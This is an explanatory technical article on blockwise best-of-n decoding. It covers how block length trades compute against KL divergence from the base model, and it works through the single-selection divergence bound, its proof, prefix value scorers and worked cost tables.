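# Blockwise best-of-n decoding: how block length trades compute against divergence from the base model

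## Selecting among complete responses

Blockwise best-of-n decoding steers a language model's output without retraining the model. The model proposes several continuations, each a few tokens long, a scorer picks the one it rates highest, and the cycle repeats until the response ends. The method extends best-of-n sampling, an older and simpler method in which the candidates are complete responses and the scorer selects only once. The theory of the blockwise method rests on a formula from best-of-n sampling that gives an upper limit on how far a single selection among n candidates can move the output distribution from the base model's.

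### Tokens, base model and reward model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, stopping when it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer. For example, a response of 200 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 6 × 10^-61. All the candidates come from the same unmodified model, called the base model or, in many papers, the reference model.

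Choosing among responses requires a measure of quality, and for most purposes nobody has an exact one. The usual substitute is a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a complete response and outputs a single number. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained theirs on human comparisons. Labellers read a Reddit post with two summaries and picked the better one. The reward model, a language model with an added output layer, learned to score summaries so that the difference between two scores matched the log odds of a labeller preferring the first. Only differences between scores matter in this scheme, so the team could choose the zero point, and set it at the average score of the human-written summaries. Their reward model scored only complete summaries, which is enough for best-of-n because it needs a score only at the end.

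### Why divergence from the base model matters

The standard measure of how far a steered model has moved from its base model is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler). If the steered model gives a response y the probability π(y) and the base model gives it p(y), then

KL = the average of ln( π(y) / p(y) ), taken over responses y from the steered model.

Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and it grows as the steered model produces more responses that the base model rarely writes. If we keep only the best half of the base model's responses, each remaining response becomes twice as likely, so the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Keeping only the best hundredth gives a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

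Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence implies that the steered model largely keeps the base model's many abilities that no particular reward model measures. Divergence also matters because the reward model learned from a limited sample of text, and its scores deserve less trust on text unlike that sample. When Stiennon and colleagues retrained their summariser with reinforcement learning, they subtracted a KL penalty from the reward, partly to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model had seen.

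Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how reward changes as the divergence grows. They used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised against a small model's score and used the large model to score the results. The large model's score first rose and then fell. This is an example of over-optimisation, in which the score being optimised keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. For best-of-n, the large model's score fitted d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β depend on the reward model, so it peaks at d = α/(2β).

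How far a policy can usefully diverge from the base model depends on the reward model's training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses an idealised case in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A divergence budget of K nats then permits a gain of at most σ√(2K). The M comparisons in the training data also limit the gain, to σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The lower limit applies, so a budget much beyond ln(pM) adds no further gain and risks over-optimisation. The paper's experiments, some of which used best-of-n, closely fitted a law of this form.

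KL divergence is still a rough measure. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for the same improvement. They point out that a change unrelated to reward adds divergence without helping or hurting, while a tiny, well-aimed change can transform a model's behaviour and add little divergence. They advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods have optimised. This advice is awkward for the field because researchers usually compare methods by their trade-off curves, which plot reward or win rate against KL divergence.

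A low divergence does not guarantee safety from a bad reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. If very large errors are rare enough (a light-tailed distribution), loosening the KL penalty can yield arbitrarily high true utility. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, some steered models score arbitrarily well when errors are heavy-tailed but give no more true utility than the base model.

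### What best-of-n does to the distribution

Best-of-n draws n complete responses to the same prompt, independently, from the base model. The reward model scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring response. The procedure is crude but works well. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the example of WebGPT, a model that browsed the web to answer questions. Picking the best of 64 answers beat the version trained with reinforcement learning, and human raters judged even the best of 4 a significant improvement.

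The distribution of the winner has an exact form. Suppose for now that no two responses have the same reward. Arrange all possible responses to a prompt from lowest to highest reward along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability under the base model. Drawing a response from the base model is then equivalent to picking a uniformly random point v in the interval and taking the response whose segment contains it. The point v is a reward quantile, so v = 0.9 means a response better than about nine tenths of what the base model would write.

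Best-of-n throws n darts and keeps the one furthest to the right. That dart lands at or below v only if all n of them do, which happens with probability v^n. Differentiating gives its density,

n·v^(n−1).

The quantile of a single sample has density 1 everywhere, and that of the best of n samples has density n·v^(n−1) at quantile v, so best-of-n multiplies the base model's probability there by n·v^(n−1). With n = 4, the best responses become four times as likely, those at the median half as likely, and those at the lower quartile one sixteenth as likely. A response that covers the quantiles from a to b has probability b^n − a^n under best-of-n, which is the form in which Beirami and colleagues state the result. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) restates it and derives the same factor for continuous distributions.

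Best-of-n uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses, so doubling every score, or applying any other strictly increasing function to the scores, would not change which response it selects.

### The divergence formula

The KL divergence of the winning dart from a single dart is the average logarithm of that factor, weighted by where the winning dart lands:

∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) · ln( n·v^(n−1) ) dv = ln n + (n−1) · ∫₀¹ n·v^(n−1) · ln v dv.

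Integration by parts turns the last integral into −1/n, which leaves

ln n − (n−1)/n.

For n = 1, the divergence is zero. For larger n, it is less than ln n, the divergence that results from keeping exactly the top 1/n of the base model's output, because best-of-n sometimes selects a response outside that top fraction. With four candidates, for example, there is a 32% chance that none of them comes from the top quarter. The difference from ln n is (n−1)/n nats, which is always less than one.

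So far the outcome has been the exact position of the dart. A user sees only the response, and every point on a response's stretch gives the same response. Going from positions to responses therefore merges outcomes, and merging outcomes can never raise a KL divergence, a fact known as the data processing inequality. Here one can check it directly. On the stretch from a to b, the factor n·v^(n−1) has the average (b^n − a^n)/(b − a), and the response contributes

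(b^n − a^n) · ln( (b^n − a^n)/(b − a) )

to the divergence. The function x ln x is convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. The contribution is then no larger than the integral of n·v^(n−1) · ln(n·v^(n−1)) over the same stretch. Adding up all the stretches shows that the divergence of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n−1)/n.

For years researchers quoted the formula as an equality. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) lists half a dozen papers that did so, including those by Stiennon and colleagues and Gao and colleagues. OpenAI's post required that the distribution have no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model with a limited response length doesn't meet this condition, because it has finitely many possible responses and each one it can write is a point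 mass. Beirami and colleagues disproved the equality and proved that the formula is an upper bound. Mroueh, who knew an early version of their work, gave a second proof, which uses the data processing inequality and also allows for tied rewards. He showed that equality holds if every response has its own reward and the reward has a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

Beirami and colleagues make the point with a coin. Take a "model" that outputs heads or tails with equal probability, and a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n draws are tails, so with probability 1/2^n. The true divergence is

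ln 2 − h(1/2^n), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x).

As n grows, h(1/2^n) approaches zero, so the divergence approaches ln 2, about 0.69 nats. It cannot exceed this because a coin that always lands heads is only twice as likely to land heads as a fair one. The formula, however, grows without limit. At n = 50 it gives 2.93 nats, more than four times the actual divergence.

For reasonably long complete responses, the error is usually negligible. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n−1)δ, which for n = 16 and δ = one in a million is less than 0.0005 nats. The error can grow when candidates repeat each other. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was loose by the time n reached about 20. Short blocks have fewer possible outcomes than whole responses, so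 their candidates are more likely to repeat. Because the formula overstates the divergence of best-of-n, a trade-off curve drawn with it understates how well the method does.

### Win rate

Reward models differ in scale, so researchers often report a win rate instead of a reward. The win rate is the fraction of comparisons in which a judge prefers the steered model's response to the base model's, with ties counted as half, so the base model scores 0.5 against itself.

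Best-of-n has a win rate of at most n/(n+1) against the base model. Suppose we draw n+1 responses from the base model, give n of them to best-of-n and use the last as the base model's response. Without ties, each response is equally likely to be the best, so the base model wins with probability 1/(n+1). Ties can only lower best-of-n's win rate. In the coin example, the base model produces heads half the time. Even a steered model that always produces heads only ties in those cases, so its win rate is 0.75.

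In this argument, the reward model that selects the winner also judges it. A different judge, such as a human reader, may well prefer the winner less often.

| Candidates n | Divergence formula (nats) | True divergence for the coin | Win-rate bound n/(n+1) | Win rate for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
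| 16 | 1.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 2.93 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.75 |

### The price of more candidates

Best-of-n achieves high reward for a given divergence from the base model. Yang and colleagues proved in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) that, under strong assumptions, it is asymptotically equivalent to the best possible trade-off between the two. However, it needs a lot of computation. Once n is more than a handful, each additional nat of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many candidates. A thousand candidates reach about 6 nats, and 60,000 reach about 10. OpenAI's researchers could typically take reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall, and they considered best-of-n suitable only for a small amount of optimisation.

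Sixteen candidates already allow a 94% win rate, so someone who cares only about win rate may never notice the problem with selecting among complete responses, which appears when good responses are rare. If the base model writes an acceptable answer once in a thousand attempts, even a set of a thousand candidates will include one only 63% of the time.

The reward gain from best-of-n is also limited. Mroueh proved that if the base model's rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most σ√(2(ln n − (n−1)/n)). This bound is 1.13σ for four candidates, doubles at 34 candidates, and doubles again at about 72,000. The base model has to finish each candidate before the reward model can score it. At 500 tokens per response, producing a single answer therefore takes 17,000 tokens with 34 candidates and 36 million with 72,000.

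## How selection block by block works

Best-of-n wastes compute because the base model finishes every candidate, even those that go wrong in the first sentence. Blockwise best-of-n drops such candidates early. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues proposed the method in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2024) as one use of a general framework in which a separate network steers an unmodified base model as it generates text.

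### The algorithm

The system starts with the prompt and an empty response, and repeats four steps.

1. Sample n blocks independently from the base model, each continuing the response so far. A block has B tokens, or fewer if the model draws the end token early.
2. Attach each block to the response so far and pass the result to the prefix scorer, a network that outputs a number for an unfinished response.
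3. Append the block with the highest score and discard the others.
4. Stop if the appended block contains the end token. Otherwise go back to step 1.

In this example, n = 4, B = 4, each word counts as one token, and a user asks how to stop bread from going stale. The scores below are invented, and each estimates the probability that a reader will call the finished reply helpful. The marker "(end)" means the model drew the end token.

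| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Slice the loaf and: 0.63 | freeze it, then toast: 0.81 | slices as needed. (end): 0.90 |
| Discarded | Bread goes stale because: 0.52 | keep it in a: 0.66 | the slices whenever you: 0.86 |
| Discarded | Put it in the: 0.41 | store it in the: 0.60 | it for ten minutes: 0.76 |
| Discarded | You can't, really. Just: 0.24 | eat it quickly. Otherwise: 0.45 | it. (end): 0.72 |

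The reply is "Slice the loaf and freeze it, then toast slices as needed." All the blocks in the second round continue "Slice the loaf and", because the first round discarded the other three openings. "Bread goes stale because" might have led to a better reply, but the base model never continues it. In the third round, the candidate "it." also finishes the reply, but the process ends there only if that candidate is selected.

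### Why unfinished text needs a value

An ordinary reward model learns from comparisons of complete responses, and that training doesn't determine how it scores an unfinished one such as "Put it in the". In *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still give unfinished responses arbitrary scores. In their extreme example, the score stays at zero until the last token and then jumps to the correct reward. With such a scorer, blockwise selection would choose at random in every round but the last. It is hard to fix this by collecting human comparisons of unfinished responses because, as Rashid and colleagues point out, people find incomplete texts hard to compare and most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

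The useful question about "Put it in the" is how the reply will probably turn out, since the next word could be "freezer" or "bin". Mudgal and colleagues therefore score an unfinished response by its value, which is the average final reward if the base model completes it without further selection:

V(prefix) = the average of r(complete response), over the base model's completions of the prefix.

The value of a complete response is its reward. The value of a prefix is the average value of its continuations, weighted by their probabilities under the base model. The invented scores in the table follow this rule. The four scores for block 2 average 0.63 and the four for block 3 average 0.81, which are the scores of the prefixes they continue. With real samples, the average of four scores would vary around the prefix's score.

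If the values are exact, blockwise selection gives an average reward at least as high as the base model's. The candidates in a round have, on average, the same value as the prefix they continue, so picking the highest-valued of n candidates never lowers the value on average. The value before the first round is the base model's average reward, and the value after the final round is the reward itself.

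Blockwise selection can still choose the wrong block, because a block's value is defined without accounting for later selection. Suppose every completion of opening A has a reward of 0.6, while half the completions of opening B have a reward of 0.9 and the other half 0.2. The value of B is only 0.55, so the system keeps A. But if one more round remains, four candidates from B would include at least one with a reward of 0.9 in 15 of 16 cases, and selecting the best would give an average reward of 0.86.

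Some methods don't need a specially trained scorer. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) presents one such method and argues that an ordinary reward model approximates the value well enough if each block ends where a unit of meaning ends. Blocks of a fixed length can end partway through a unit, as the openings in the table illustrate.

### Training the prefix scorer

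Mudgal and colleagues train a network to predict a prefix's value, which is the average reward of the base model's completions, without generating those completions. Estimating the value directly would take too much compute, because the base model would have to write many complete responses for every candidate block. The paper gives two ways to train the network.

CD-FUDGE takes its name from FUDGE, an earlier method for steering text with a prefix scorer. The base model writes complete responses, the reward model scores them, and every prefix of a response receives that response's final reward as its label. Training then minimises the squared error

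½ × the sum over all prefixes of (V(prefix) − r(complete response))².

An individual label can be badly wrong, because a response can open well and then get much worse. Training with squared error corrects for this. When the same opening occurs in many responses, the prediction with the smallest error is the average of their rewards, which is the value. Mudgal and colleagues proved that, under standard regularity conditions, this training converges to the same scorer as training on the true values. The proof requires the responses to come from the base model, since otherwise the labels average over completions from a different source.

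CD-Q uses the averaging rule instead. For an unfinished prefix, the training target is the scorer's own expected value one token later:

target = the sum over next tokens z of p(z | prefix) × V(prefix + z).

The CD-Q target is the actual reward only when the response is complete. Suppose the base model would continue a prefix with one token 70% of the time and another 30%, and the scorer currently assigns the resulting prefixes values of 0.8 and 0.2. The CD-Q target is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If the reward is 1 for a helpful reply and 0 for an unhelpful one, the CD-FUDGE label for the same prefix would be 1 or 0, depending on whether one particular continuation produced a helpful reply.

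CD-Q's targets are therefore less noisy, but early in training they are mostly wrong because they come from an untrained scorer. They become accurate first at the end of the response, then at progressively earlier positions as training continues. The training procedure holds each target fixed while adjusting the prediction, a technique that Mudgal and colleagues adapted from deep Q-networks in reinforcement learning. CD-Q can be trained on previously scored responses from any source, but computing its targets requires the base model's next-token probabilities. When the reward was response length, Mudgal and colleagues found CD-FUDGE's predictions much noisier than CD-Q's.

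A value is an average, so the value of a weighted sum of rewards equals the same weighted sum of their separate values. An operator can therefore combine several scorers while the model is writing. Mudgal and colleagues steered a dialogue model towards helpful and harmless replies and found that the replies also grew longer. Adding a penalty from a length scorer kept the length steady without retraining, though it lowered the win rate. They also applied scorers trained with one PaLM 2 model to two other models in the family. The results were about as good as those of best-of-n, even though a value is strictly defined for one base model.

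### Between single tokens and complete responses

If the block length B is at least as long as every candidate response, there is only one round and the scorer evaluates only complete responses, so the method is best-of-n. At the other extreme, when B = 1, the system samples n single tokens at every position and keeps the one with the highest value.

Selecting among sampled tokens is not the only way to steer at every token. Mudgal and colleagues also describe token reweighting, which changes the probabilities before anything is drawn:

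new probability of token z ∝ p(z | prefix) × exp(λ × V(prefix + z)).

The number λ sets the strength of the steering, and λ = 0 gives back the base model. This steering rule is provably the only one that maximises λ times the expected gain in value at the next token, minus the KL divergence of the next-token distribution from the base model's.

Suppose the next token is either a common one, with base-model probability 0.8 and value 0.4, or a rare one, with probability 0.2 and value 0.9. Reweighting with λ = 2 raises the rare token's probability to 0.40. Selection with n = 4 picks the rare token whenever it appears among the four samples, so its probability rises to 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. If the rare token's value is instead 0.41, the choice hardly matters. Reweighting then leaves its probability at about 0.20, but selection still picks it 59% of the time because selection depends only on the ranking.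 Blockwise selection, like best-of-n, can therefore diverge from the base model over negligible differences in score.

Token reweighting needs the base model's probabilities and a value for each candidate token. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) counts k scorer calls per position for k candidates, although Mudgal and colleagues need only one call because their scorer outputs values for all next tokens at once. Blockwise selection needs only text samples from the base model. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a closely related method to steer GPT-3.5 without access to its internal probabilities.

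That method is a form of beam search. Ordinary beam search, as the survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) describes it, keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial texts at every step and returns the most probable complete one. Zhou and colleagues keep W partial responses, sample K blocks to continue each, and retain the best W of the W × K results. They score each result by the log-ratio of the probabilities that two small models give it, one tuned to human preferences and one untuned. With W = 1, the procedure keeps a single path and selects exactly as blockwise best-of-n does. With W = 2 in the bread example, it would have kept "Bread goes stale because" after the first round. Mudgal and colleagues chose to look only one block ahead on a single path because running a large model takes a lot of compute. More recent work, such as *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), includes versions that keep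 several paths.

### In what sense the method acts on n^m completions

Beirami and colleagues write that blockwise decoding effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete responses. They are counting the possible sequences of choices. Picking one of n candidates in each of m rounds allows n^m sequences, or 64 in the bread example.

The base model wrote only n × m = 12 blocks in this example, and two of them completed a reply. Most of the 64 combinations of those blocks are ungrammatical, such as "Bread goes stale because keep it in a". The model sampled the later blocks as continuations of one opening, and they don't fit the others.

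To get 64 genuine replies, the base model would have to write four continuations for each of the four openings, then four more for each of the resulting 16 texts. That makes a tree of 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 blocks. Blockwise selection follows a single path through this tree. Choosing the first block rules out 48 of the 64 endings, and the next two choices rule out 12 and 3 more. The base model never writes most of those endings, and the only evidence against them is the score at the point where they branched off. Each score reflects only an average over everything that might follow.

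*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a special case in which the counting argument is literally true. It requires that the distribution of each part of the response does not depend on what precedes it, and that the reward of the whole is the average of the rewards of its parts. All n^m combinations are then legitimate responses, and the best of them consists of the best candidate at each position, so choosing block by block finds it with only n × m samples. According to the paper, a language model certainly violates the first condition and almost certainly the second. The second fails when, for example, two pieces of advice are each good alone but contradict each other in the same reply, so their rewards do not add up.

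Even in this special case, the best of n^m combinations is worse than the best of n^m independent responses, because the combinations reuse the same few blocks. Suppose the reward of a response is the sum of its block rewards, and each of these follows a standard normal distribution. The best of four blocks then has an average reward of 1.03, so three selected blocks average 3.09 in total. The best of 64 independent three-block responses would average about 4.06, and the best of about 17 would match 3.09. With ten blocks, there are just over a million combinations, but the selected response is only as good as the best of roughly a thousand independent ones. That is still much better than the best of four independent responses, which would take the same amount of generated text.

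### Tokens, scorer calls and waiting time

Each of the m rounds produces n blocks of B tokens, so the base model generates about n × m × B tokens. This is roughly nL regardless of block length, the same as best-of-n with the same n. Rounding up the last block adds a little, and candidates that end early subtract a little. The bread example used 46 tokens instead of 48 because one candidate stopped after two tokens.

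The number of scorer calls depends on block length. Best-of-n makes n calls, and blockwise selection makes n × m. The compute per call depends on the scorer's design. A scorer that must reread the whole response so far at every call processes about nL(m + 1)/2 tokens in total. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), which scores possible next tokens at every position, avoids this rereading by using a scorer that reads strictly from left to right. Its internal results for earlier tokens stay the same when new ones follow, so it can store them and process only the new tokens. This reduces the total to about nL for any block length.

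The table gives the figures for n = 4 and a response of 512 tokens, leaving out the prompt.

| Block length B | Rounds m | Tokens generated | Scorer calls | Tokens scored, re-reading | Tokens scored, with stored results | Tokens to wait for first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 525,312 | 2,048 | 1 |
| 32 | 16 | 2,048 | 64 | 17,408 | 2,048 | 32 |
| 128 | 4 | 2,048 | 16 | 5,120 | 2,048 | 128 |
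| 512 | 1 | 2,048 | 4 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 512 |

Counting only generated tokens can leave out much of the computation. Mudgal and colleagues fine-tuned their scorer from the same small PaLM 2 model that served as the base model. At that size, scoring a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as generating one, so scoring about doubles the computation even with stored results. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* used the much smaller GPT-2 small as its scorer. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* warns that when a reward model takes a lot of computation to run, scoring at every step can be impractical.

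Short blocks reduce the wait before the first text appears. Best-of-n can't show anything until the candidates are complete, because any of them might still be selected. Blockwise selection can show each block as soon as it is selected, since no later step revises it. If the n candidates run in parallel at 50 tokens per second, the first text appears after about 0.6 seconds with 32-token blocks and about 10 seconds with complete 512-token responses, plus the time for one round of scoring. Mudgal and colleagues suggest that this makes the method suitable for streaming, in which the user reads the response while the model is still writing it. The full response doesn't finish any sooner, though, because the base model still has to write 512 tokens in sequence and pause for scoring after each of the 16 blocks.

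## How divergence adds up over blocks

Blockwise decoding makes a best-of-n selection for each block, and each selection can move the output further from the base model. Beirami and colleagues proved that the total divergence is at most the average number of selections times the upper bound for a single selection.

### The theorem

For blocks of B tokens and n candidates per round, the theorem gives

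KL(blockwise ‖ base) ≤ E[⌈L/B⌉] × (ln n − (n−1)/n).

Here L is the length of a response, m = ⌈L/B⌉ is its number of blocks, and E is the average over responses from the steered model. The last factor is the limit for a single best-of-n selection. If a block is at least as long as any response, m is 1 and the formula reduces to that limit. Mudgal and colleagues used the same formula to draw their trade-off curves.

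The average is over each response's block count after rounding up. Suppose B = 64, and half the responses have 16 tokens while the other half have 240. The short responses take one block and the long ones take four, so the average is 2.5. Dividing the average length of 128 tokens by 64 would give only 2, and with n = 4 the bound would be 1.27 nats instead of 1.59.

### The proof

The proof starts from the log-ratio ln(π(y)/p(y)), whose average over steered responses is the KL divergence. Cut the response y into its blocks z₁, z₂, …, z_m. Both models write from left to right, so the probability of y is the product of the probabilities of its blocks, each conditional on the prompt and the blocks before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

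ln(π(y)/p(y)) = ln(π(z₁)/p(z₁)) + ln(π(z₂ | z₁)/p(z₂ | z₁)) + … 

This is exact because every block but the last has B tokens, so a response can divide into blocks in only one way. *End-to-End Guarantees for Masked Diffusion Models under Conditional Mixing* (2026) uses the same identity, the chain rule for KL divergence, for a different kind of language model that also produces blocks from left to right.

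In a single round, with the text so far held fixed, the n candidates are independent draws from the base model's distribution over next blocks, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n applied to a block instead of a full response, with the text so far added to the prompt. The average log-ratio of the selected block is therefore at most ln n − (n−1)/n, whatever the text so far. The bound also covers blocks that stop early at the end token, since they are among the possible outcomes.

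After the first block, the response has either ended, in which case nothing more is added, or the system faces the same task with a longer prompt. Write D(prompt) for the divergence of everything still to come, and c for the single-selection limit. Then

D(prompt) ≤ c + Pr(the response continues) × the average of D(prompt + first block), over responses that continue.

The same inequality applies to the D on the right, and so on until the response ends. Each round therefore adds at most c times the probability that a response reaches it. Suppose half the responses end after one block, a quarter after two and a quarter after three. Then all of them reach round one, half reach round two and a quarter reach round three. These probabilities sum to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, which is the average number of blocks per response. With n = 4, the bound is 1.75 × 0.636 = 1.11 nats.

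### Any scorer will do

The proof doesn't depend on how good the scorer is. Beirami and colleagues remark that the bound holds wherever the scores of unfinished text come from. An accurate value network, an ordinary reward model applied to fragments and a network with random weights all get the same bound. If the system ignored the scores and picked a candidate at random, the true divergence would be zero, but with four candidates and 16 rounds the bound would still be 10.18 nats. The bound depends only on the number of rounds and the number of candidates in each, so it doesn't show whether the selections improved the response.

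Ties between scores don't break the bound either, because Mroueh's proof for a single selection allows for them. A scorer whose ranking changes with the candidates is a harder case. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that steers towards several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the method shifts weight towards the objectives that are doing worst among the current candidates. A block can therefore rank above a rival in one set of candidates and below the same rival in another.

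The single-selection limit still holds in this case. If a group of blocks has total probability t under the base model, at least one of the n candidates comes from that group with probability 1 − (1−t)^n, so the winner comes from it with at most that probability. A fixed ranking reaches this maximum for its top-ranked blocks, for every t. No other rule for picking one of n candidates can concentrate the output more, so none can exceed the divergence limit.

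### Whose length counts

The theorem uses the length of the steered model's responses, which selection can change, as it did in Mudgal and colleagues' dialogue experiments. Suppose the base model averages 128 tokens and selection doubles this to 256. With n = 4 and B = 16, a bound computed from the base model's lengths would be about 5.1 nats, half the correct figure. A scorer that gives longer answers higher scores therefore raises the bound even if n and B stay the same.

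Son and colleagues published bounds that show a small effect of this kind. The bounds are for a baseline that weights its two objectives equally, with responses of up to 256 tokens. With 16-token blocks, the bound was 2.82 nats for two candidates and 28.14 for sixteen. Dividing each by its single-selection limit gives an average of 14.6 blocks per response for two candidates and 15.3 for sixteen, so responses apparently grew slightly longer under stronger selection. They had little room to grow further because the token limit capped them at 16 blocks.

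The published figures for 256-token blocks are harder to explain. A response of at most 256 tokens fits in one block, but the published bounds imply about 1.6 blocks on average. Rounding is one possible reason, because a full-length response would count as two blocks if the count included even one extra token. The block counts for B = 16 may be slightly too high for the same reason.

### Shorter blocks with the same number of candidates

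The tables from here on are original calculations that apply the formula to chosen settings, not published measurements. This table uses four candidates per round and responses of exactly 256 tokens.

| Block length B | Rounds m | Divergence bound (nats) | Tokens generated | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 0.64 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 64 | 4 | 2.55 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.18 | 1,024 | 64 |
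| 1 | 256 | 162.89 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With n fixed, shorter blocks require the same amount of generation but more scorer calls. *CoDe* (Singh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the same count for image diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture over T denoising steps. Selecting among N candidates every B steps takes NT denoising steps for any B, and NT/B calls to the reward model. T is the same for every image, so the number of selection rounds is known in advance, unlike with text.

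*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that more frequent selection in an image model raised reward but also increased divergence and computation time. The interval between gradient-based corrections stayed the same.

Mudgal and colleagues looked only at divergences below 10 nats, because they expected significant overfitting beyond that. If we apply the same ceiling to the bound, four candidates per block allow at most 15 rounds, so a 256-token response needs blocks of at least 18 tokens. Two candidates allow at most 51 rounds, so the blocks need at least six tokens. Single-token blocks exceed the ceiling even with two candidates, which give a bound of 49 nats.

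### Fewer candidates for the same bound

Short blocks save computation when the operator also lowers n. In this table, the divergence bound stays near 2.9 nats for a response of L = 240 tokens.

| Rounds m | Block length B | Candidates n | Divergence bound (nats) | Tokens generated | Scorer calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 50 | 2.93 | 12,000 (50L) | 50 |
| 3 | 80 | 6 | 2.88 | 1,440 (6L) | 18 |
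| 15 | 16 | 2 | 2.90 | 480 (2L) | 30 |

Using several rounds saves compute because the divergence bound for a single round grows only about logarithmically with the number of candidates. Reaching a bound of 2.9 nats takes 50 candidates in one round, but only six per round in three rounds, each contributing 0.96 nats. Each round samples only its own block, so the three rounds together generate as much text as six full responses, rather than 50. The saving is larger at higher divergence. A bound of about 10 nats takes roughly 60,000 candidates in one round or 75 per round in three rounds. Fifteen rounds of four candidates each give a bound of 9.5 nats.

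Published experiments show exchanges of about this size. With response length as the reward, Mudgal and colleagues found that blockwise selection with six candidates and best-of-50 gave very similar length and divergence. Since they computed both divergences with the formula, the match implies about three rounds of selection per response. In Singh and colleagues' experiment with a small diffusion model trained on points in a plane, 2 to 10 candidates per block gave the same trade-off between win rate and divergence as 30 to 500 complete samples.

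Going from one round to three cuts generation by 44L, but going from three to fifteen cuts it by only another 4L and raises the number of scorer calls from 18 to 30. More rounds can't reduce generation below 2L, because each round needs at least two candidates to choose between. A sixteenth round would also raise the bound above 3 nats.

### Why m rounds of n are not best-of-n^m

Beirami and colleagues motivate the theorem with the idea that blockwise selection has an "effective n" that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so divergence grows linearly. This effective n is smaller than n^m, the number of possible sequences of choices over m rounds. With six candidates in each of three rounds, n^m is 216. The single-selection formula gives 4.38 nats for best-of-216, while the blockwise bound is 2.88 nats.

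Both procedures have the same ceiling. Picking one of n draws can make an outcome at most n times as likely, so three rounds of six can make a response at most 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as likely, as can best-of-216. A steered model whose every response reached that ceiling would have a divergence of ln 216, or 5.38 nats. Both formulas start from this number and subtract something for imperfect selection:

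- best-of-n^m: m ln n − (n^m − 1)/n^m
- blockwise: m ln n − m(n−1)/n

Best-of-216 makes one selection and loses 0.995 nats. Blockwise selection with six candidates per round loses 0.83 nats in each of three rounds, or 2.5 in total. The loss arises because a winner can fall outside the top 1/n, which is more likely to happen at least once over several rounds. All three blockwise winners come from the top sixth of their rounds with a probability of 29%, while the winner among 216 complete responses comes from the top 1/216 with a probability of 63%.

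Blockwise selection also has far less text to choose from: 18 blocks, the length of six complete responses, against 216.

The last column of this table shows how many complete responses best-of-n would need for the same bound as blockwise selection.

| Candidates n | Rounds m | n^m | Blockwise bound (nats) | Bound for best-of-n^m (nats) | Complete responses for the blockwise bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
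| 6 | 3 | 216 | 2.88 | 4.38 | about 47 |
| 4 | 4 | 256 | 2.55 | 4.55 | about 34 |
| 2 | 15 | 32,768 | 2.90 | 9.40 | about 48 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.3 billion | 10.18 | 21.18 | about 72,000 |

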